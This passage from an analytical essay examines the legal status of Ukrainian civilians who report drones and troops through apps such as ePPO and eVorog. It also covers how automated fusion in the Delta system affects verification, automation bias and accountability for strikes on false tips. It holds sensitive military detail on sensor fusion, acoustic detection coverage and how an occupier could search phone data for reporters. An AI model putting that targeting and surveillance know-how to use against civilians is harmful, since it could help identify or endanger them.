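Some people in the US military also want states to warn civilians. Captain Ryan Davis, a special forces officer, supports civilian reporting and wants governments to prepare for it. In *Resistance in Total Defense* (2026), he writes that governments must tell people that reporting enemy movements will make them direct participants in hostilities. That claim is too broad, because some eVorog reports are too remote from any attack to count as direct participation, but the warning errs on the side of caution.

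Davis also makes a more dangerous mistake by suggesting that civilians who report early in an invasion could qualify as prisoners of war under the rule on mass uprisings. Someone who only sends a report does not qualify. Davis suggests that knowing about this protection might encourage civilians to act as sensors, but a notice based on his reading would be worse than no notice, because it would persuade people to take a risk by promising protection they don't have.

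### Clear notices

The military lawyer Dan Maurer has proposed a blunt disclaimer that users would have to read before they download ePPO. Hathaway and colleagues list what states should tell people: that the enemy may be allowed to attack them and their property, that they have no immunity from criminal prosecution, and that the enemy may detain them. In ePPO, the text could be short:

> Russian forces may be legally entitled to attack you while you report a missile, drone or aircraft. If they capture you, they may detain or prosecute you, and you will not be a prisoner of war. Deleting the app may not remove all evidence that you used it.

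The notice should appear at registration, with an update for existing users. Showing it before every report would cost seconds that gunners need.

Some people would decide not to take part. If a tenth of ePPO's users left and reports fell by the same proportion, gunners would still receive about 16 reports per drone, down from the earlier estimate of 18. The loss could be serious in a village with only two or three users, but on average it looks tolerable.

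Russia might also quote the notice as an admission that every user is a target. To limit this risk, the notice should refer to the moment of reporting and avoid calling users "combatants". Withholding the notice would not make users safer, and Russia could make the same argument without it.

### Keeping reporting out of everyday apps

As long as Diia is linked to reporting, anyone who has the app may come under suspicion. The ICRC recommends that states separate military digital services from civilian ones as far as feasible. If the same servers handled passports and targeting data, an attack on them could also cut people off from benefits and documents. Zhou argues that states should plan the separation in peacetime.

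Davis instead recommends that governments build hidden reporting features into widely used apps before a war and switch them on after an invasion. People would already have the app and know how to use it, and civilians who reported could plausibly claim to have installed it for something else. But everyone else with the app would come under suspicion too.

Separating the reporting tools from Diia reverses that tradeoff. It makes most Diia users safer, but a resident of an occupied town has no innocent explanation for having a dedicated reporting app. ePPO is already a separate app, so Ukraine could complete the separation fairly easily by replacing the direct Diia login with a token that proves only that Diia has verified the user. For eVorog, the least bad option may be a link that leaves nothing on the phone's home screen. Users would then have to find the real link without an official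 app, and more of them would mistake imitation chatbots for the real one.

### Separating warning from targeting

*Citizen Sensors* recommends at least two user roles within a reporting app. Observers would send reports and receive warnings, while only the military could see flight paths and other targeting data. This would keep useful information from the enemy, but it wouldn't change the observers' legal position, because their reports would still go to the gunners.

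An app would put civilians who report in the same position as Sentry's volunteers in Syria only if it had one button for warning other civilians and another for informing the military. It would also have to keep the two streams of reports separate. If the air force secretly received both, the state would be deceiving its own citizens about the risk of reporting.

This remedy could reduce interceptions more than a notice would. If only two people hear a drone and one of them presses the warning button, the gunners have a single bearing and can't work out where the drone is. An enemy soldier who sees someone pointing a phone at the sky can't tell which button they pressed, so the benefit would be mostly legal. The remedy would still give a choice to people who want to help their neighbours but not the military.

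### Storing less data

People who reported could be killed if Russia obtained a list of them. Hathaway and colleagues cite a 2022 leak of personal information from the driving licence database on Diia, and repeat The Economist's warning that a similar leak of informants' data could be "a death sentence". Even the ICRC, which has every reason to be careful with such data, was hacked in 2022, and the hackers gained access to the names and locations of missing people, detainees and children separated from their families.

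*Citizen Sensors* suggests leaving identity checks to an outside company. Ukraine could also delete the link between a name and a sighting after a day or two, when most sightings are too old to act on. This would weaken protection against false reports, since investigators could no longer trace a liar a month later, and analysts would need another way to record each user's reliability.

Deletion would also make eVorog's evidence of war crimes harder to use in court. eVorog could ask users whether they are reporting a target or a crime and keep names only with reports of crimes, preferably on a separate system. A witness under occupation might reasonably choose to wait until it is safe to give their name.

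### Narrower doctrine and treaty reform

Hathaway and colleagues want the United States to bring its Law of War Manual closer to the ICRC's narrow approach. They argue that the broad approach, which can allow attacks on repeat participants between their acts, grew out of campaigns against people who built roadside bombs. The officials who wrote the manual were almost certainly not thinking of someone photographing an invading army from home.

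They also argue that the law requires changing the manual, because only a few states have openly adopted the broad approach and because states must take constant care to spare civilians. This legal argument is weaker than the policy argument. The small number of adopting states shows that the broad approach isn't settled customary law, but it doesn't show that the narrow one is. The duty of constant care supports caution in individual attacks more than it supports a particular definition of "direct participation".

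The change would prevent American commanders from attacking some repeat participants between their acts. The United States could limit this effect by narrowing the rule for people who only send reports and keeping it for those who build bombs. A revision wouldn't bind Russia, so it would do little for Ukrainians now, but it would make it harder for other armies in later wars to cite American doctrine when they attack civilians who send reports.

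A treaty could settle what a state owes the civilians it asks to report, for every state that joined it. Hathaway and colleagues call for a new effort by the ICRC and willing states to tighten the standards for targeting civilians. Case Western Reserve University School of Law (2025) convened thirty experts in September 2024 to discuss whether IHL needs strengthening for modern warfare, and they met three more times that autumn. A useful treaty rule might limit a civilian's loss of protection to the time spent reporting and require states to warn the people they ask to report.

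Negotiations would take years, and states that favour the broad approach could use them to write it into law. The ICRC's experts couldn't agree on what direct participation means, and governments at war are unlikely to find it easier. The Global IHL Initiative is less ambitious and issues guidance on existing law. This avoids reopening the Geneva Conventions, but a government that ignores the guidance breaks no new obligation. Ukraine could add a notice to ePPO without waiting for either process.

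## What does automated fusion change in law and responsibility?

To warn ePPO's users accurately, Ukraine must know how the law treats a report that software has merged with many others. The rules on direct participation are easiest to apply when one person passes a sighting to another, who acts on it. With automated fusion, a gunner may fire based on a mark that combines eighteen phone reports with radar data, without knowing which of them produced it.

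### Reports that made no difference

If the software would have put the drone in the same place without the eighteenth report, the person who sent that report could argue that it played no part in the attack. An engineer can test this claim by removing the report, running the program again and checking whether the drone's calculated position changes. Nobody could test it reliably if a human analyst had combined the reports.

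The result wouldn't settle the legal question, because even a redundant report can count as direct participation. The ICRC also counts acts that cause harm only in conjunction with other acts. This makes sense for civilian reports, since two compass bearings can locate a drone that neither could locate alone. If eighteen people report the same drone, the software could probably locate it without any one of their reports. A rule that considered each report separately would then imply that none of the eighteen had helped.

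The argument is stronger for a report that the software gives no weight, perhaps because it repeats a Telegram post. At the ICRC's meetings, the experts discussed a woman who repeatedly looked into a building to show attackers where soldiers were hiding. They considered the decisive question to be how important her information was to a particular military operation. A report with no weight has no importance in that sense. But the legal test applies at the moment the sender presses the button, when the sender can't know whether the report will be given any weight. Fusion therefore probably changes little for people who report missiles through ePPO.

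Automated fusion matters more when nobody uses a report straight away. Delta never deletes data, according to CSIS, so a sighting could contribute to a strike months later. Hathaway and colleagues describe shorter delays involving Molfar, a Ukrainian company that uses public posts to locate Russian units. Ukraine attacked one site two days after Molfar supplied the location and reportedly struck another after a month.

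A delay doesn't by itself make a contribution indirect. Someone who lays a mine causes harm directly, even if it explodes much later. But a mine needs no further decision, whereas a stored report has no effect until somebody chooses the target and plans an attack. The report is closer to the ICRC's example of a driver who takes ammunition from a factory to a port, for shipment to a distant storehouse. That driver does not participate directly in hostilities, while one who delivers ammunition to an active firing position almost certainly does. A resident who photographs a barracks for a planned strike is more like the second driver, even if bad weather then delays the strike by a month.

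The US manual would treat more stored reports as direct participation in hostilities, because it includes acts that substantially help an enemy to sustain combat operations. Under the ICRC's approach, even someone whose report does count as direct participation regains protection once they have sent it, and a strike that uses the report a month later doesn't remove that protection.

Software can also learn from a report without using it to find a target. In March 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, by then defence minister, confirmed that battlefield data was training the targeting models in Delta, according to cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*. It is unclear whether this data includes civilians' pictures. If it does, one photograph of a tank could slightly improve the detection of thousands of other tanks. The photographer would still only be adding to Ukraine's general ability to fight, as a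 weapons designer does, which the ICRC considers indirect participation.

### A phone that listens while its owner sleeps

Volunteers in Lithuania's Drone Radar network install an app, and their phones then detect drones without further action from them. Lithuania is at peace, and the detections go to a public map. The legal case would be harder if a country at war sent such detections to its gunners, which is still hypothetical.

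If, for example, a government hid the listening function in a weather app, an owner who didn't know about it would keep protection for the same reason as the unwitting Premise contributors in Michael Schmitt's Lieber Institute article.

Volunteers who understand the purpose have less of an excuse. They have deliberately set up a military sensor, much as someone lays a mine, and it may send far more reports than they would by hand. It seems odd for them to be better protected from attack than a person who has pressed ePPO's button five times in three years.

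The best reply is that civilians lose protection because of what they are doing at the time. Even a civilian who lays mines regains protection after returning from the site. Installing an app in case drones come is general preparation, which the ICRC doesn't count as direct participation in hostilities. An owner who is asleep when the phone detects an engine isn't carrying out a hostile act, and the phone would keep detecting engines if the owner were killed.

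By contrast, an owner who hears that drones are approaching and carries the phone to the roof to give gunners a better signal is probably participating directly in hostilities while doing so, because they are acting to help with a particular attack. The broadest reading of direct participation also includes people who merely keep a reporting app ready for use, so under it every volunteer could lack protection from attack at all times.

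The enemy might also treat the phone itself as a target. Civilian property becomes a military objective if its use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction would offer a definite military advantage. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* apply this rule to technology companies. Destroying one phone among thousands would rarely offer such an advantage, and an attacker would still have to count the owner's likely death as civilian harm. The company's central server would be a much more valuable target.

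### What a confidence score leaves out

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Software may give them a percentage, but they can't tell from it what anybody has checked.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that before any report there is a 20 percent chance that Russian soldiers are using a particular school. A resident then reports soldiers there, and such a report is four times as likely if they are there as if they aren't. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, a 50 percent chance.

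Suppose one program turns the report into an alert, and another copies the alert into a daily summary. A third program treats all three items as separate sources, so it multiplies the odds by four three times. The last row of the table shows a different case, in which a drone crew films soldiers at the school and the video is 16 times as likely if the soldiers are based there as if they are not.

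| Information in the system | Odds | Score on the screen | What anyone has checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 1 to 1 | 50 percent | Nothing |
| The report and an alert based on it | 4 to 1 | 80 percent | Nothing |
| The report, the alert and a summary of the alert | 16 to 1 | 94 percent | Nothing |
| The report and a drone video | 16 to 1 | 94 percent | A drone crew has looked at the school |

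A commander who sees only a score of 94 percent can't tell whether a drone crew has confirmed a tip or nobody has checked it. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) warns that when several systems contribute to the same decision, an error in one can cascade.

Even an accurate score would give the commander only part of the information needed. A 94 percent chance that soldiers are in the school does not show whether families are sheltering in the basement. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, argues that relying too much on computational models can displace the judgement needed to decide whether an attack is proportionate.

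One defence of such scores is that Article 57 requires only what is feasible. An air-defence crew may have four minutes, and a fused estimate may be the best verification it can get. If the crew fires at a drone that isn't there, it usually just wastes ammunition, but a commander who attacks a school with no soldiers in it may kill children. There is also more often time to send a drone to check a school, because a school doesn't move.

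### Do people question the software?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information casts doubt on it. An operator may attack a false target because the software recommended it, or miss a real missile because the map didn't show it.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment in which 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, similar in age and education, who had done the same task in an earlier survey. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated.

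This is encouraging, but a survey that took a median of 12 minutes can't show how a tired gunner behaves during a mass attack. Only 45 percent of the invited cadets completed it. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't prove West Point's training made the difference.

Earlier experiments may have exaggerated automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that didn't find the bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. The evidence was much weaker in studies that found the bias under similarly realistic conditions.

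Gunners are experts with a lot at stake, so they may question software more than online workers do. But reliable software can make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Improving Delta could therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

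People can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. Training operators simply to distrust software would make this kind of error more likely.

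A test with air-defence crews could measure both errors. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) gave participants 12 emergency medical cases, with correct AI recommendations in nine and wrong ones in three. Anyone who accepted every recommendation would be right 75 percent of the time, so the number of wrong recommendations people reject is more revealing than their overall accuracy. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compares two displays for judging property listings. One shows a single fused verdict, and the other adds a verdict for each type of information. Ukraine could show some crews only a fused mark and others the same mark with separate entries for radar, microphones and phones, then count how many false marks each group accepted and how many true ones it rejected.

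The most demanding trial might borrow from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). In the study's final round, an AI assistant argued for a wrong answer to the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. The equivalent for a gunner would be hearing a drone overhead while the map shows nothing.

### What the ICRC and governments want

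The ICRC accepts that commanders may use decision-support software. In its submission, it recommends that they never base a legal assessment on the software's output alone, and that they check the output against all other reasonably available intelligence. It also recommends that developers let users see how much weight each dataset carries and how current it is, and suggests that forces slow down at some points to leave time for thought.

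The ICRC (2026) wants new, legally binding rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A gunner who looks at a mark from the ePPO app and decides whether to fire is using decision support, so those rules wouldn't directly cover the app.

The campaign group Article 36 wants stricter limits on decision support as well. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) call on states to halt AI-driven target recommendations until international rules are in place. Taken literally, this could stop gunners from using software to predict where a missile will be in ten minutes. Ukraine is unlikely to accept that, and an exception for incoming missiles and drones would make the proposal much easier to defend.

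Governments have mostly agreed on general principles. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that urges them to train personnel to make informed judgements and reduce automation bias. In May 2025, the provisional text of a UN expert group on autonomous weapons also included measures to detect and correct that bias.

In practice, states value speed. Kahn and colleagues report that US commanders in the war against Iran used the Maven Smart System to get targeting information in minutes instead of hours or days. Before 2026, an American unit using Maven with only 20 people had matched a targeting cell from the Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff. With so few people involved, perhaps nobody will remember where a particular piece of information came from.

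Ukraine's planned Marichka system requires the commander to verify the data and leaves the final decision to them, according to Sereda in *The ‘Marichka’ AI system will reduce the time taken to make decisions*. Its developers haven't explained how much of the saved planning time commanders should spend on verification.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it. The ICRC recommends new tests and an updated legal review whenever a change alters what a system does. Delta had more than 30 releases in 2022, about one every 12 days, so a full review of each would be unrealistic. But before every release, developers could automatically test the system on a fixed set of difficult cases, including three copies of the same false tip.

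### Who answers for a strike that began with a false tip?

Suppose a resident wrongly reports soldiers in a school, the software counts the tip three times, an analyst forwards it and a commander orders a strike that kills children. Kate Devitt of the University of Queensland studies responsibility for civilian harm by teams of humans and AI. She draws on the 2023 Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which distinguishes several kinds of responsibility, including causing harm, being morally accountable for it, being legally liable for it, and having a duty to do something about it. The resident helped cause the deaths whether the report was a mistake or a lie, but is much less blameworthy if it was an honest mistake.

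| Person | When they would be at fault | Records that would help to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | They knew that the report was false | The original message, its time and location, and whether they claimed to have seen the soldiers |
| Developer | They knew, or should have known, that the software counted copies as separate sources | Test results, known faults and the software version in use |
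| Analyst | They presented the tip as confirmed without checking it | What the screen showed and which checks they made |
| Commander | They ordered the attack without doing what was feasible to verify the target | The information, time and drones available, and the order |

The commander has the clearest legal duty. The ICRC holds that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must judge whether it is lawful and remain accountable for that judgement. The state is also responsible under Additional Protocol I for what its armed forces do, even if no one can prove which officer or program caused the mistake.

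Automated fusion could leave each person with a plausible excuse. The developer didn't order the strike, the analyst trusted the program, and the commander trusted the analyst. Devitt argues that misinformed people aren't morally blameworthy unless they kept themselves from learning the truth. She also fears that society will punish operators after an incident while the people who built and deployed the system face little accountability.

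Automated fusion does not change the commander's legal duty, since commanders have always relied on information that passed through many people. It may even make investigation easier, because software can keep a more complete record than a series of phone calls. But a single software fault can recur many times. Devitt draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who distinguishes genuine accidents from civilian deaths that result from an institution's rules and procedures. One tip counted three times may look like an accident. If the program triple-counts every tip, more wrongful strikes are predictable, and anyone who knowingly leaves it in use shares the blame for them.

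With good provenance records, investigators could run the same version of the software on the same inputs and see how it reached 94 percent. Delta already stores source information for each object, which is a good start. But if the records show only who approved the strike, the operator will be the easiest person to blame. Investigators also need to know which faults the developers had found and whether they had warned users. The ICRC recommends reviewing how these systems perform after use, and suspending a system with a serious problem until its developers have fixed and retested it.

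A complete record would endanger the civilians who sent reports if Russia stole it. Ukraine could replace each name with a random number, which would still let analysts see when several reports came from the same phone.

### Searching phone data for people who report

An occupier could apply similar analysis to phone records to look for people who report on its forces. For example, it might search for phones that had been near several targets shortly before Ukraine struck them.

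Russian soldiers have searched phones and killed people they suspected of reporting, and both sides in the Donbas have located phones by their signals. Israel has used a system called Lavender to search large databases of suspected combatants in Gaza. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that AI models trained on commercial personal data could help armies produce target lists. However, it is conjecture that Russia or any other state has used AI to identify civilians who report through an app.

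Using software to search for civilians who send reports would produce many false suspects, because few people send them. Suppose an occupied city has 100,000 phone owners, of whom 200 send reports. If the software flags 90 percent of those 200 and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, its list will contain 180 people who have sent reports and 998 who have not, so about 85 percent of the people listed will have reported nothing. A stricter setting might flag only half of the 200 and wrongly flag 0.1 percent of everyone else. The list would then contain 100 people who had sent reports and about 100 who had not.

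People choose how much confidence they require before acting on a system's output. Early accounts of Israel's Lavender system described operators who had only seconds to approve a target. Kahn and colleagues think those accounts are probably wrong and attribute the system's use to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. An occupier that accepted a low confidence level could detain thousands of people because of a few hundred reports. The ICRC's advice to cross-check AI output applies to detention as well as to attacks.

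Accurate software would weaken one of Nils Melzer's arguments for the "revolving door", that soldiers can't reliably find out who has taken part in hostilities before. It wouldn't affect his other argument, that the revolving door prevents attacks on people who pose no threat at that moment. Under the broad approach, armed forces could use a list of repeat reporters to choose whom to attack.

Fusion can also protect civilians who report sightings. If Ukraine attacks only after a drone or satellite has confirmed a sighting, Russian investigators can't assume that a resident revealed the target. A delay between the report and the strike also makes phone records harder to interpret. Neither protects someone if a soldier searches their phone and finds the picture they sent.

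### Requiring corroboration

Automated fusion could make wrongful strikes less likely if its designers required independent evidence. For instance, they could keep any building off the target list until a recent drone or satellite image confirmed the report. The false tip about the school would then not put it on the list, however many times the software copied the tip. Requiring separate sources is safer here than requiring a minimum probability, because copies of the same report can raise the probability without adding evidence.

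The same rule would be harmful if applied to missiles. The only person in a village with ePPO may be the only one to notice a missile, and gunners could miss it if they wait for corroboration. Software could apply the strict rule to buildings and show gunners clearly labeled single reports of objects in the air.

The ICRC also suggests using AI to detect civilians and protected emblems and warn forces about them. Civilian reports could help with this. A message that families are sheltering in a basement could stop or delay a strike, and its sender would be trying to protect civilians, much like the volunteers who used Sentry in Syria.

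### Could microphones replace spotters?

Acoustic sensors could remove much of the need to ask civilians for help with air defence. Ukraine's military Skyfortress network works without any civilian having to participate in hostilities, and using microphones avoids the risk that people report something they read on Telegram as something they heard. The military should still avoid putting its sensors on homes where it can, because each sensor is a potential target.

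The number of sensors needed depends on the task. Ukraine controls roughly 480,000 square kilometres. At the densities that Drone Radar's developer estimated for Lithuania, covering that area would take about 1,200 phones to get a rough idea of drones' paths and about 290,000 to follow them in real time. It should take fewer purpose-built outdoor microphones, because they can pick up sound from farther away than an old phone by a window.

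Microphones also work while ePPO's users are asleep. But wind and traffic noise interfere with them, and a glide bomb has no engine for them to detect. People can still report some of what microphones miss. Microphones also cannot reveal which building in occupied Melitopol the soldiers sleep in. They could therefore replace many reports to ePPO but few to eVorog, whose users in occupied towns face the greatest danger.
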